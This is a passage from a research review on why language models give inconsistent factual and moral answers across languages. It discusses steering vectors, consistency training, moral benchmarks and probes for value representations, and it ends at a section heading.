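Gemma 2 2B became more accurate and more consistent with English, and did best with γ between 2 and 3. A negative γ, which pushed the states away from English, made the model perform worse. Because the vector is an average over many questions, it cannot supply the answer to any one of them. The small model must already have contained usable information, which it used better after the push. Steering did little for the larger models, and in Qwen 2.5 32B it sometimes appeared to increase consistency but reduce accuracy. The larger models' remaining inconsistency therefore seems to have another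 cause, although Lim and colleagues also suggest that a single added direction may be too crude for a large model.

The finding about size seems to conflict with Lindsey and colleagues' feature comparison, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did. Both findings could be true if, as with Basirat's separate regions, the language part of the hidden states is stronger in larger models but the concept part stays shared. Separate stores of knowledge would produce the same results, and neither the lens nor the plot can distinguish between the two explanations.

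### The right answer and the wrong word

When asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama-2-7B answered 多伦多 ("Toronto"), although the logit lens had shown "Ottawa" in its middle layers. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, describe this as a failed language transition. When they averaged over many wrong answers in Llama-2 and BLOOM, they also found that the right answer rose in the rankings through the middle layers and the wrong one overtook it only near the end.

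Their repair skips the last layers. They used questions that the model had answered correctly to fit a linear map from a late layer *n* to the final layer *N*:

h_N ≈ W · h_n + b

They fitted one map per language for all types of fact. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2, with *n* = 30 of 32 layers, and from 43.2% to 51.7% in a small version of BLOOM. Fine-tuning (further training) on a similar number of examples raised accuracy only to 72.3% in Llama-2 and lowered it to 31.7% in BLOOM. For the answers that the shortcut corrected, the state at layer *n* still contained the necessary information, and the later layers caused the error.

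Other evidence suggests that such failures are common in some settings but account for a minority of errors overall. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had models translate words in 108 language pairs and traced a significant share of the failures to this last stage, especially when the target language had little training text. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in six languages. The correct English word had ranked first in the middle layers in 21.7% of the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the last stage partly because they examined facts that the model could recall in English. Lu and colleagues counted every error, probably including facts that the model had not learned in any language.

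Lu and colleagues found that Llama correctly translated 56.1% of the answers when asked to translate them directly, but answered only 21.3% of the factual questions correctly. They therefore subtracted the average hidden state on factual questions from the average on translation requests and added the difference at layer 21. In cases where the right English answer had appeared in the middle layers, this raised the share of right final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. A second vector, which they took from prompts with five worked examples and added at layer 3, helped the model find the English answer. Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average. This suggests that when the model failed to find the English answer or to translate it, the reason was partly that it did not use abilities it already had.

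Training can address the same problem. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a set of 58,807 facts, written as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. In one Spanish example, the middle layers of OLMo-2-7B pointed to "London", but the model did not produce "Londres". The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer in the right language and a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages were correct. After training, "Londres" overtook "London" in the late layers. On a separate test without answer options, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in languages used in training and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others.

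Most of that gain came from fewer incoherent replies, such as random numbers or the word "what", so the "Londres" case is not typical. In languages with Latin script, the untrained model often gave the right answer in English, and training introduced nearly as many of these errors as it removed. In languages such as Chinese, the model more often gave the wrong fact in the right language. The better scores therefore do not show that training mainly fixed the language transition.

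Von Rad and colleagues also tried direct consistency optimisation (DCO), which trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language. In Qwen-2.5-7B, DCO raised the share of facts that the model got right in all 12 languages from 5.3% to 11.8%. Accuracy hardly changed when the model had to answer without options, so a model can become more consistent at choosing from a list without getting better at producing the answer.

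### Random variation and empty agreement

Part of the inconsistency may come from sampling rather than from any of these three stages. Models usually choose their answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even in one language. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that this variation is a key reason why models do worse in languages other than the one in which they learned a fact. Methods that combined several responses improved transfer by up to 12 points. Combining responses cancels random errors but leaves systematic ones, so this part of the gap was random variation around an answer the model could already reach. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports that answers vary significantly more between runs in languages with less training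 text.

Some researchers therefore compare whole distributions of answers. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) drew 20 open-ended answers per question from models including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick and still found systematic instability across languages.

Consistency also rises with accuracy, because two correct answers to a factual question must agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates the two by comparing methods only among pairs of answers with the same status: both correct, one correct or both incorrect. Pairs in which both answers are wrong are the most revealing, because any agreement between them doesn't follow from accuracy.

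A model's answers can agree more across languages while becoming less accurate. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of increasing consistency on the same models and tests. One of them, INCLINE, maps hidden states from other languages toward English while the model runs. The researchers fitted it on simple facts, then applied it to the model Aya on a four-option knowledge test. Aya's consistency score rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. It was choosing nearly the same letter every time, which is the answering habit described in hypothesis D.

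DCO was the most reliable method in this comparison. It raised consistency for all three models on all three tests, usually along with accuracy. But when Qi and colleagues trained on simple facts and tested on the four-option questions, consistency barely changed. It improved by 4 to 7 points when they trained on common-sense questions that also used option letters. The training seems to align how a model answers one kind of task more than it improves a general link between languages. Training a model to be consistent about facts such as capital cities may therefore not make it more consistent on moral questions, such as those about diaries.

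### Which failures could change a moral verdict

None of these studies tested moral verdicts, so applying their results to the diary question is an inference. Late translation errors should matter less for a one-word verdict than for a fact about a person or a place, because "wrong" is a common word in any major language and many tests ask only for "yes", "no" or a letter. A model that cannot translate "London" into "Londres" may still have no trouble writing ग़लत, the Hindi word for "wrong".

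In the experiments of Ravisankar and colleagues, the model answered reading questions with the same Latin option letters in every language, so it had no answer word to translate. Llama-3.1-8B still got 80.3% of the questions right in English, 72.0% in French and 55.4% in Hindi. Most of that gap must arise before the output word, in how the model reads the passage and options or works out the answer.

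The late layers could still affect a verdict if they do more than translate. Replacing Ottawa with Toronto changes the answer as well as the word, and in the earlier question about the Japanese school year the late layers replaced September with April. If a model's middle layers gave the two verdicts on the diary almost equal weight, a bias in the late layers towards one of the two Hindi words could decide the answer. This should matter most in close cases, and hardly at all when the model strongly favours one verdict.

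Errors in encoding the question are likely to matter more, although they will seldom involve names. A moral question usually depends on relationships and circumstances, such as who owns the diary and whether the owner agreed. If the model represents "without permission" poorly in Hindi, it evaluates a different act, and even a perfectly shared "judge" step will then return a different verdict. A longer dilemma contains more details that the model can misrepresent. One test would be to add an English gloss to the words that carry those details, as "フランス (France)" does for a name. If the Hindi verdict then changed to match the English one, and a gloss on an irrelevant word did not have the same effect, that would point to an encoding problem.

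Drift in the middle layers could also matter, especially in large models. If these models keep partly separate knowledge for each language, a question in Hindi may activate different associations with friendship and privacy than the same question in another language, even when the model interprets every word correctly. That would be closer to the parallel routes of hypothesis C than to a misreading of the question.

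Random variation complicates any count of differing verdicts. Take the earlier example of a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 95% in English and 55% in Hindi, and suppose that it samples each answer once. The English and Hindi verdicts will differ with probability

0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.455

If a model answering in Hindi gives one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, two Hindi answers to the same question will differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495, slightly more often than answers differ between the two languages. A flip rate between languages therefore means little without the flip rate between repeated runs in each language.

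The language of a question can also hint at the setting. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. If the question names no country, the answers differ because the model is in effect answering about two places, and making them match would introduce an error.

Qi and colleagues checked for this side effect on questions about local customs and facts. Consistency training caused no systematic loss of accuracy when the model chose from a list. It occasionally reduced accuracy in open-ended answers, mostly outside English and by at most 4.3 points. They could measure those losses because the questions came with correct answers for each culture. Disputed moral questions have no such answers, so a lower flip rate wouldn't show whether a repair had removed a misreading or erased a reasonable difference.

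## Moral verdicts that differ while the stated reasoning converges

When a model answers the same moral questions in several languages, its verdicts tend to differ more than its explanations. In the largest of the studies below, Farid and colleagues conclude that models apply much the same moral ideas in every language but reach different verdicts. That would favour a shared "judge" step over parallel routes, provided the scores measure moral judgment and the explanations reflect how the models reached their verdicts.

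### Earlier benchmarks

An early version of the pattern appeared in models that are now old. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2Chat-70B the Defining Issues Test, which psychologists use to study how people reason about dilemmas. In one of the nine dilemmas, a software engineer named Timmy can either fix a bug that threatens customers' privacy or officiate at his best friend's wedding. The model chooses a side or answers "can't decide", then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations, which receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 points. The "post-conventional" score is the total for considerations that appeal to general principles rather than self-interest or social rules.

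These scores were much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and ChatGPT's score in Hindi was no better than that of a random ranking. GPT-4 varied least between languages. English and Russian both had high reasoning scores, yet the verdicts in the two languages differed considerably. But similar scores can reflect different reasoning, because considerations that favour opposite sides can receive the same points.

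Each model also leaned toward one answer. GPT-4 mostly answered that the person should not do the act, Llama2Chat more often answered that they should, and ChatGPT often answered "can't decide". Khandelwal and colleagues had shuffled the options, so the models were not simply preferring a position in the list, but they could still tend to give a particular answer regardless of the dilemma.

In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 2,170 scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On one-sentence scenarios, GPT-4 was right in 96.5% of cases in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese, while Llama-3-8B fell from 88.3% in English to 63.0% in Indonesian. Most differences between languages were not statistically significant, which the researchers mistakenly took as a sign of inconsistency. A significant result would have been evidence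 of a difference, but a non-significant one can mean either that there was no difference or that the test was too weak to detect it.

Accuracy also measures consistency only indirectly. If a model is right on 80% of two-option questions in each of two languages, its verdicts could match on every question or differ on up to 40% of them. The flip rate directly measures how often the verdicts differ.

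In a second experiment in the same study, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B further on deliberately wrong labels in one language at a time. On the one-sentence scenarios, wrong Vietnamese labels lowered accuracy by 14.7 points in Vietnamese but by less than 2 points each in English, Chinese and Russian, as parallel routes would predict. Wrong English labels lowered accuracy in Chinese by 7.3 points, almost as much as in English (8.1), which seems to fit English-like judgment better. On paragraph-length scenarios, wrong Vietnamese labels lowered accuracy in every other language by 5 to 12 points. How far moral training carries over therefore depends on the language and the test, and none of the four hypotheses predicts all three results.

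### Thirteen models in six languages

Farid and colleagues used newer models and moral labels from more than one language community. Their 13 open models have 2 to 70 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The models answered in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish on four benchmarks:

- MoralExceptQA has 148 English cases in which breaking a rule might be acceptable.
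- ETHICS is a large English collection with separate tests for common sense, duty, justice, well-being and virtue.
- CMoralEval consists of Chinese scenarios with labels from Chinese annotators, of which the study used 6,072 items.
- UniMoral has 194 dilemmas for which speakers of each language chose between two actions.

The team translated the first three into the other languages. They scored verdicts with weighted F1, which equals 1 when every verdict matches the human label.

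English had the highest average on every test that originated in English, from 0.72 on MoralExceptQA to 0.93 on common sense. On CMoralEval, the paper gives the top score to Russian, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. Guessing between two equally common answers would score about 0.5, so the models were hardly matching the Chinese labels in any language. On UniMoral, the average fell from 0.75 in English to 0.32 in Hindi, but individual models differed widely:

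| UniMoral score | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Farid and colleagues treat UniMoral as a native benchmark and conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the labels can explain the English advantage. The way UniMoral was built weakens that argument. Kumar and Jurgens (2025) report in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* that a language model wrote the scenarios in English, modeling some on psychologists' dilemmas and rephrasing others from Reddit posts. A translation program then produced versions in the other five languages, which people checked. Only the human choices are native to each language,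 so English still has the advantage of the original wording.

Those choices are also a noisy standard, because only three people per language judged each dilemma. Suppose that speakers of a language divide 60 to 40 on a dilemma. The majority among three of them will match the majority of all speakers with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Even a model that always gave the majority view would then match the label only about 65% of the time.

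### Competence, format and values in one score

The lowest scores are too low to reflect moral disagreement alone. If the two labels are equally common, a model that gives the same answer to every question scores an F1 of 0.67 on that label and 0 on the other, for a weighted average of 0.33. The Hindi average of 0.32 is about what a fixed answer would get. Gemma 4 26B scored only 0.13 in Arabic on this test but 0.98 in Arabic on the common-sense test, so it could evidently read Arabic moral scenarios and the low score must have another cause.

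Unusable replies are one possible explanation for the differing verdicts. The models had to return their answers in a strict data format with a number for the verdict, and Farid and colleagues print one Hindi reply that contained no usable verdict. Some prompts also allowed the answer "uncertain", which cannot match a label of yes or no. A model might also reverse the meaning of 0 and 1 in one language. On the ETHICS test of duties, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in English, 0.94 in Russian and 0.13 in Hindi, while OLMo-2-32B, trained mainly on English text, scored 0.90 in Hindi. A model's general ability in Hindi or the values of Hindi speakers would not easily explain both models' results.

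The flip rates point to another problem with the scores. On UniMoral, the models' verdicts in English, Spanish and Russian differed on only 9 to 13% of dilemmas for each pair of languages, yet the average score was 18 points lower in Russian than in English. If the labels were the same in both languages, verdicts that differ on 13% of items could not produce an accuracy gap of more than 13 points. The scores are F1 rather than accuracy, so this limit is not exact, but the size of the gap suggests that differing verdicts don't explain all of it. Russian speakers may have chosen differently from English speakers while the models gave much the same verdict in both languages, or unusable replies may have lowered the score without being counted in the flip rates.

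So a low score can mean that a model misread the dilemma, failed to answer in the required form, or understood the dilemma but disagreed with three Russian speakers. The flip rate does not depend on labels, and it shows real variation. On the benchmarks that originated in English, verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish on 18% of items, from those in Russian on 20%, and from those in Chinese on 21%. These figures still include differences caused by translation errors and any random variation between runs.

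### What the explanations share

Farid and colleagues analyzed the explanations of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had the best overall score. They used Llama-3.3-70B to grade how much each explanation drew on ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on overall well-being, was the most prominent in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with a share of 0.38 to 0.56. In Hindi, the most prominent was deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, with a share of 0.38. The explanations also followed similar steps in every language, such as identifying the problem and applying an ethical theory.

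An expert checked 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and mostly agreed with the grader. The average error in the theory scores was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi. The expert did not check explanations in the other four languages.

A more serious difficulty is that many of the prompts specified which theory to use. In the Hindi prompt for the well-being test, for example, the model had to act as an expert in utilitarian ethics and choose the option with the best overall welfare. Other prompts named deontology or virtue ethics. If a model receives equivalent instructions in six languages, its explanations should mention similar theories even if it reaches its verdicts quite differently. The shares are also weighted by the number of items, so UniMoral's 194 dilemmas have little effect compared with the thousands of items in ETHICS and CMoralEval.

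The explanations may not describe what produced the verdict. The models wrote step-by-step thoughts, then a verdict, then a brief justification, so only the thoughts could have influenced the verdict. The graders, however, read the thoughts and the justification together. Khandelwal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people, too, often reach a moral verdict by intuition and find reasons afterwards. The prompts also asked for reasoning in the language of the question, so the results combine the effects of the input and reasoning languages.

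A grader that counts ethical theories can also miss differences in how a model understood the case. In one item, a person stops exercising because their trainer, who has overworked herself, is taking a break. The model accepted this excuse in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish but rejected it in Arabic. In English, it accepted the excuse because it considered the trainer's overwork a fair and relevant factor, whereas in Russian it reasoned that breaks caused by overload might mean the trainer was inefficient.

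Farid and colleagues also asked whether the verdicts follow the values of the people who speak each language. Across 264,897 verdicts on translated items, the models were more likely in four of the six languages to judge a scenario "permissible" if it contained more words related to care and harm. On UniMoral, they compared the models' choices with the values that human annotators reported in a questionnaire. Care had no significant association with the choices in any language, and the few significant associations for other values followed no common pattern. With 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could have missed real associations, so this is only weak evidence that the models ignore local values.

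### Little copying from the training text

Models might give similar explanations in every language because they repeat the same training documents. Farid and colleagues tested this with OLMo-2-32B, whose training text is public. They searched that text for exact matches with passages in 26,382 of the model's English responses and about 7,000 of its responses in other languages. Only about 3.1% of the words and word fragments in the English responses fell within a matched passage. On UniMoral, the share ranged from 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Correct and incorrect responses overlapped with the training text equally often.

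The paper concludes that models form moral abstractions from varied sources instead of copying judgments. The low overlap is evidence against large-scale copying, but the search tool capped the density of matches at 5%, which may have lowered the figure. An exact search also misses paraphrases and translations, so a model could repeat an English article's argument in Hindi without producing a match. Only about 1% of the matched text was in the verdict, but the verdict was a single number and left almost nothing to match.

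The sources of the matches varied by language. More than 90% of the documents matched to English responses came from one large web collection, compared with 18% for Russian. Farid and colleagues interpret this as similar reasoning with different origins, but note that a match does not show that a document caused a verdict.

### How culture enters

Switching a question to Hindi can make a model's verdict reflect Indian customs only if the language activates what the model knows about those customs.

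In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) show that asking a question in a local language often fails to produce the local answer. GPT-4o, asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, answered "orange", but it correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. They then gave seven models questions with one American and one local answer, in languages including Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. In Gemma 2 9B, a question in the local language produced the local answer in 55 to 62% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" raised the figure to between 86 and 91%. Even a single word for a local dish, city or currency produced much of this increase.

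To find where this knowledge takes effect, the team also copied hidden states at the last token from prompts with a cultural cue into prompts without one. The local answer became likely between layers 23 and 30, within the range where Lim and colleagues found that the languages mostly overlap in the same model. A steering vector built from English prompts made answers in other languages more local, and a vector built from questions about personal names worked on questions about cities. Cultural context thus seems partly separate from language and available across languages. These questions were about names, cities and customs, though, and models may use cultural knowledge differently in moral verdicts.

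*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) also suggests that culture and language are partly separable. The study looked for neurons active mainly for one language in Wikipedia text, and for neurons active mainly for one culture in a collection that included proverbs, surveys and stories. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not language neurons, and most of these were in the upper layers. Disabling only these neurons worsened the model's predictions of cultural text about 76% as much as disabling all the culture neurons did.

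Part of this separation may come from the method. The cultural texts included dialect and slang, so some "culture" neurons may respond to a style of writing. The researchers also counted only the most selective 1% of neurons as language neurons, and neurons that just missed the cut-off could still carry information about language. They measured text prediction and did not test whether disabling the neurons changes a model's advice or moral verdicts.

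At first sight, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, point the other way. They traced the connections between features in Gemma 2 2B as it completed 50 statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They scaled the connection weights *w* in each circuit to add up to 1 and compared two circuits with the formula

overlap = Σ min(w₁, w₂) / Σ max(w₁, w₂)

A score of 1 means the circuits are identical, and 0 means they share no connections. Statements about the same country in two clearly different languages, such as English and Chinese, had an overlap of only 0.01 to 0.03. The overlap was usually much higher for statements in the same language about different countries, such as 0.56 for English statements about the United States and the United Kingdom.

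This is weaker evidence for parallel routes than it looks, because two statements in one language also share most of their words, while translations share almost none. The measure also covers the whole circuit, including the early and late layers, where Lindsey and colleagues found that features are highly specific to each language. The total could therefore be low even if the languages share an evaluation in the middle layers. Cho and colleagues did not change any of the features to see which ones affected the answers.

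Language has a clearer cultural effect on longer answers. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, asked five models 20 general advice questions in six languages. None of the questions mentioned a culture. They translated the answers into English and had another model classify their cultural context. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the original language. The judging model may have relied on traces of translation, but the result fits with Veselovsky and colleagues' figures if language gives a weak cultural cue, because such a cue can show in many places in an open-ended answer but only once in a choice between two options.

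### Which hypotheses fit

The evidence best fits a largely shared evaluation whose input or output is distorted in some languages. Gemma 4 26B scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on the common-sense test in all six languages, as one would expect from a single "judge" step when the questions are clear and the answer format works. The collapse of the model's scores in Arabic and Hindi on UniMoral would then come from the "read" or "write" step. The high scores do not prove that the "judge" step is shared, because separate routes that had all learned the same simple norms could also produce them.

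The results do not show whether such a shared evaluation is English-like or language-neutral. The higher scores in English would be expected if it were English-like, but they could also arise because most tests were originally written in English and the models were trained on far more English text.

The parallel-routes explanation is weakest in its cultural form, in which a model judges in Hindi as Hindi speakers do because it learned from their writing. The poor match with Hindi speakers' choices does not support this idea, and the pumpkin example shows that a model can know a local fact but not use it when asked in the local language. A weaker version remains possible, in which the routes are partly separate but differ more in quality than in values. If wrong Vietnamese labels mostly affected results in Vietnamese, that would fit this version.

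A habit of favoring one answer cannot explain scores above 0.9, since always giving the same answer would score about a third. It is still a good explanation for some of the lowest scores, and perhaps for the general leanings of the 2024 models.

Researchers could help separate the effects of culture and language by asking the diary question in English and in Hindi, each with and without the sentence "I live in India". If the sentence changed the verdict in both languages and switching to Hindi alone did not, the model would be applying what it knows about India through a process that both languages can use. If only switching to Hindi changed the verdict, a misreading, a format failure or a separate process for Hindi would be more likely.

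## Whether values are represented once for all languages

A single "judge" step for all languages would need a shared input, such as one representation of harm or fairness that the model uses in both Hindi and English. Researchers have looked for such representations in three ways. They train a linear probe on hidden states from one language and test it on another, to see whether the model encodes a value in the same direction in both. They add a steering vector from one language while the model answers in another, to see whether the later layers respond to that direction in both. They train the model further in one language and check whether its answers change in the others.

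### Value directions in 16 languages

An early study found that value directions were similar across languages, but not equally so. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, machine-translated English examples of seven values, including fairness and common-sense morality, into 15 other languages. For each value and language, they took pairs of opposite texts, such as a harmless and a harmful request, and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token:

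v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

The direction *v* detected the value in a new pair if v · h₊ was greater than v · h₋, which would happen half the time by chance. In the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, the directions detected the value in over 81% of pairs in 10 of the 12 languages in its training text.

Directions for the same value were most similar across languages in the middle layers. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the languages with the least training text, were the least similar to the others. In Llama-2, the English directions differed from those for the other languages, which were more like one another. This fits poorly with hypothesis A, because a model that turned every language into an English-like representation should have English directions that resemble the rest.

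In Llama-2 and Qwen, a direction from a language with a lot of training text often detected a value in another language at least as well as that language's own direction did. Transfer the other way was less common. As with the English steering vectors of Schut and colleagues, this may be because a model's states give a cleaner estimate of a direction in the languages it handles best.

### English and Chinese probes

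Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, studied a finer division of values in Llama-3.1, based on moral foundations theory. The theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, which makes ten categories. A probe choosing among all ten was right 65.6% of the time in English at layer 17, its best layer, and about 63% of the time in Chinese. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

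They then trained a separate probe for each category in each language. Each probe had to tell sentences in its category from sentences in the other nine, first in its own language and then in the other. Their "transfer discrepancy" compares the two directions of transfer:

δ = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

The arrow points from the training language to the test language, so a negative δ means the Chinese probe works better on English than the English probe does on Chinese.

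| Category | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese probes transfer better |
| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Chinese probes transfer better |
| Authority, virtue | +0.22 | English probes transfer better |
| Sanctity, virtue | +0.30 | English probes transfer better |
| Sanctity, vice | between −0.06 and +0.06 | both transfer well |
| Fairness, vice; loyalty, virtue; authority, vice | between −0.06 and +0.06 | both transfer poorly |

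A δ near zero does not mean that the languages share a representation, because δ would be zero whether both probes scored 90% or 55% in the other language. Of the four categories with small discrepancies, only the vice of sanctity, which covers degradation and impurity, transferred well in both directions.

Hu and colleagues offer cultural explanations for the larger discrepancies. They suggest that the model's Chinese representation of care includes the Confucian idea of *ren*, a benevolence broader than avoiding harm, which would explain why a Chinese probe recognises English care but an English probe doesn't recognise Chinese care. For sanctity, they suggest that English training text contains more varied religious writing. Both explanations are conjecture, since the paper doesn't test them.

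The way the team built the sentences suggests simpler explanations. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the English and Chinese sentences around keywords from two separate dictionaries of moral terms, so they are not translations of each other. Each sentence had to contain its keyword, as in "I showed genuine compassion and gave money". A probe could therefore do well by detecting a family of related words, without any representation of whether the act is right.

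The dictionaries also define the categories differently. The Chinese one lists an idiom for refusing bribes under loyalty, although an English reader would probably put it under fairness. It lists 示威 ("protest demonstration") as a violation of authority. An English loyalty probe that doesn't flag a sentence about an incorruptible official is marked wrong, even if the model has represented the sentence well.

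Some of the discrepancy could even arise when both languages use the same direction for a value. Suppose, as in the averaging experiments of Dumas and colleagues, that a hidden state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*. A probe with a threshold fitted to English could then place nearly every Chinese sentence on the same side of it, because *l* has changed. The earlier method of Xu, Dong and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing two texts in the same language, so that the language part cancels:

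v · (c₊ + l) − v · (c₋ + l) = v · (c₊ − c₋)

Liga and colleagues examined 14 sets of features from sparse autoencoders, using English phrases about morality and about other norms, such as manners and prudence. When the prompt ended in "morally", 12 of the 14 sets had more features that separated moral phrases from the other norms than features that separated one of those other norms from another. Without that word, only three did. Features that seem to track moral content may therefore mostly track moral vocabulary, and the same could be true of a probe. A better test of the diary question would use descriptions of the act without words such as "wrong" or "betray" in either language.

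### Neurons for social bias

Languages seem to share individual neurons less than they share value directions. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) studied three models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave each model sentences with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive", and measured how much each neuron increased the difference in probability between "Women" and "Men". For each language, they kept the 500 neurons with the largest effect. English and Chinese seemed to share more of these neurons than English and Filipino did.

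The neurons found this way affect the models' answers. When the researchers set them to zero, scores on a separate test of bias fell by 22% to 85%, depending on the model. But the method scored particular answer words, and most of the neurons were in the deepest layers, where models select words in the output language. Low overlap between English and Filipino may therefore reflect different words for "women" more than different stereotypes.

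### Chinese value vectors in other languages

In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* called it an open question whether a steering vector derived from English text would work on prompts in other languages. A large study of Chinese values has since tested the same kind of transfer from Chinese to other languages.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, built a set of dilemmas around 12 values that they call Chinese Social Values, such as harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. A language model wrote the dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*. Human reviewers filtered them, and the team translated the remaining 14,400 into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for 86,400 items in total. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action that upholds one of the values and an action that sacrifices it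 for something else, such as personal gain.

Before any steering, the answers depended on the language, especially in Mistral-7B. Its average support for the value-upholding actions, on a scale up to 100, was 63.6 in Chinese, 79.6 in Japanese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian. In one dilemma, the governor of a mountain county must decide whether to allow resorts that would help the economy but could damage wildlife habitats. Mistral rated, from 0 to 4, how closely its own choice resembled allowing the resorts in the name of local freedom. It answered 0 in Chinese, 2 in English, 3 in Japanese and 4 in Russian.

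The researchers then computed a vector for each value from the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of action. Vectors from the Chinese items consistently raised support for the values in five other languages. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that representations of values are partly shared across languages.

It may seem odd that one vector works in every language when the unsteered answers differ so much. A simplified model shows how both can be true. Suppose that the later layers read support for a value along a direction *v* of length 1, so that support in language ℓ is v · h_ℓ. Steering with strength α then gives

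v · (h_ℓ + αv) = v · h_ℓ + α

The increase α is the same in every language, but the starting point v · h_ℓ depends on how the model represents the dilemma. The model can use one scale for a value and still place the same dilemma at different points on it in different languages. In the resort case, Mistral's Chinese explanation stressed wildlife and its Russian one stressed freedom and growth, so the model may have weighted the same facts differently.

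A model could also have a shared scale if it evaluated Chinese and Russian text separately but represented the results along the same direction. A decisive test would have to locate where in the model the evaluation happens.

The question format is a further problem, because the value-upholding action is always Option A and the paper reports no randomisation of the order. One of its two measures is the probability that the model chooses A over B, which would also rise if a vector made the model favour the first option. The transfer result uses the other measure, in which the model sees only Option A and rates how much it resembles its own choice. Order cannot affect this rating, but a vector that made the model more inclined to agree in general could raise it. If the vector also raised ratings for the opposite action, it would not be acting on the value. Liga and colleagues found a direction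 that made both acts in a pair look better, so such an effect is possible, but the prompts never elicit a rating of the opposite action.

Vectors for things other than values also carry over between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found that vectors for kinds of figurative language raised the average success rate from 12.1% to 20.4% when used in a different language from the one they came from. Transfer between languages therefore does not show that a model handles values in a special way. A model's refusal of harmful requests also depends on an internal direction that is largely shared between languages. However, Ivanova (2026) found in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that directions from languages with weak safety training transfer poorly.

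### Steering political opinions

For political opinions, vectors seem to work more evenly across languages after researchers have matched up the languages. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models the Political Compass Test in 33 languages. The test places answers on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The models' answers varied by language. In a comparison of five European languages, German answers leaned progressive on both axes, while English answers leaned slightly conservative, mainly on economics.

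The team then tried to push two models of about 7 billion parameters toward neutral answers. Separate vectors for each language reduced the political lean unevenly, and less reliably in Asian languages with little training text. Their alternative first aligns each language's hidden states with the English states using an orthogonal transformation, which rotates or reflects them without changing the distances between them. It then uses one vector for all the languages, which reduced the lean more consistently.

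The transformation would be unnecessary if every language already encoded political positions in exactly the same directions. Its success suggests that the languages arrange political positions in similar ways but in different orientations, which is a weaker similarity than sharing one representation. The evidence is limited because the new method also adjusted the strength of steering to the model's confidence, which may explain part of the result. Moving every answer toward neutral also makes languages agree, whether or not they share any political concepts. Nadeem and colleagues also note that using English as the reference may bring in assumptions from English.

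### Training in English, testing in five languages

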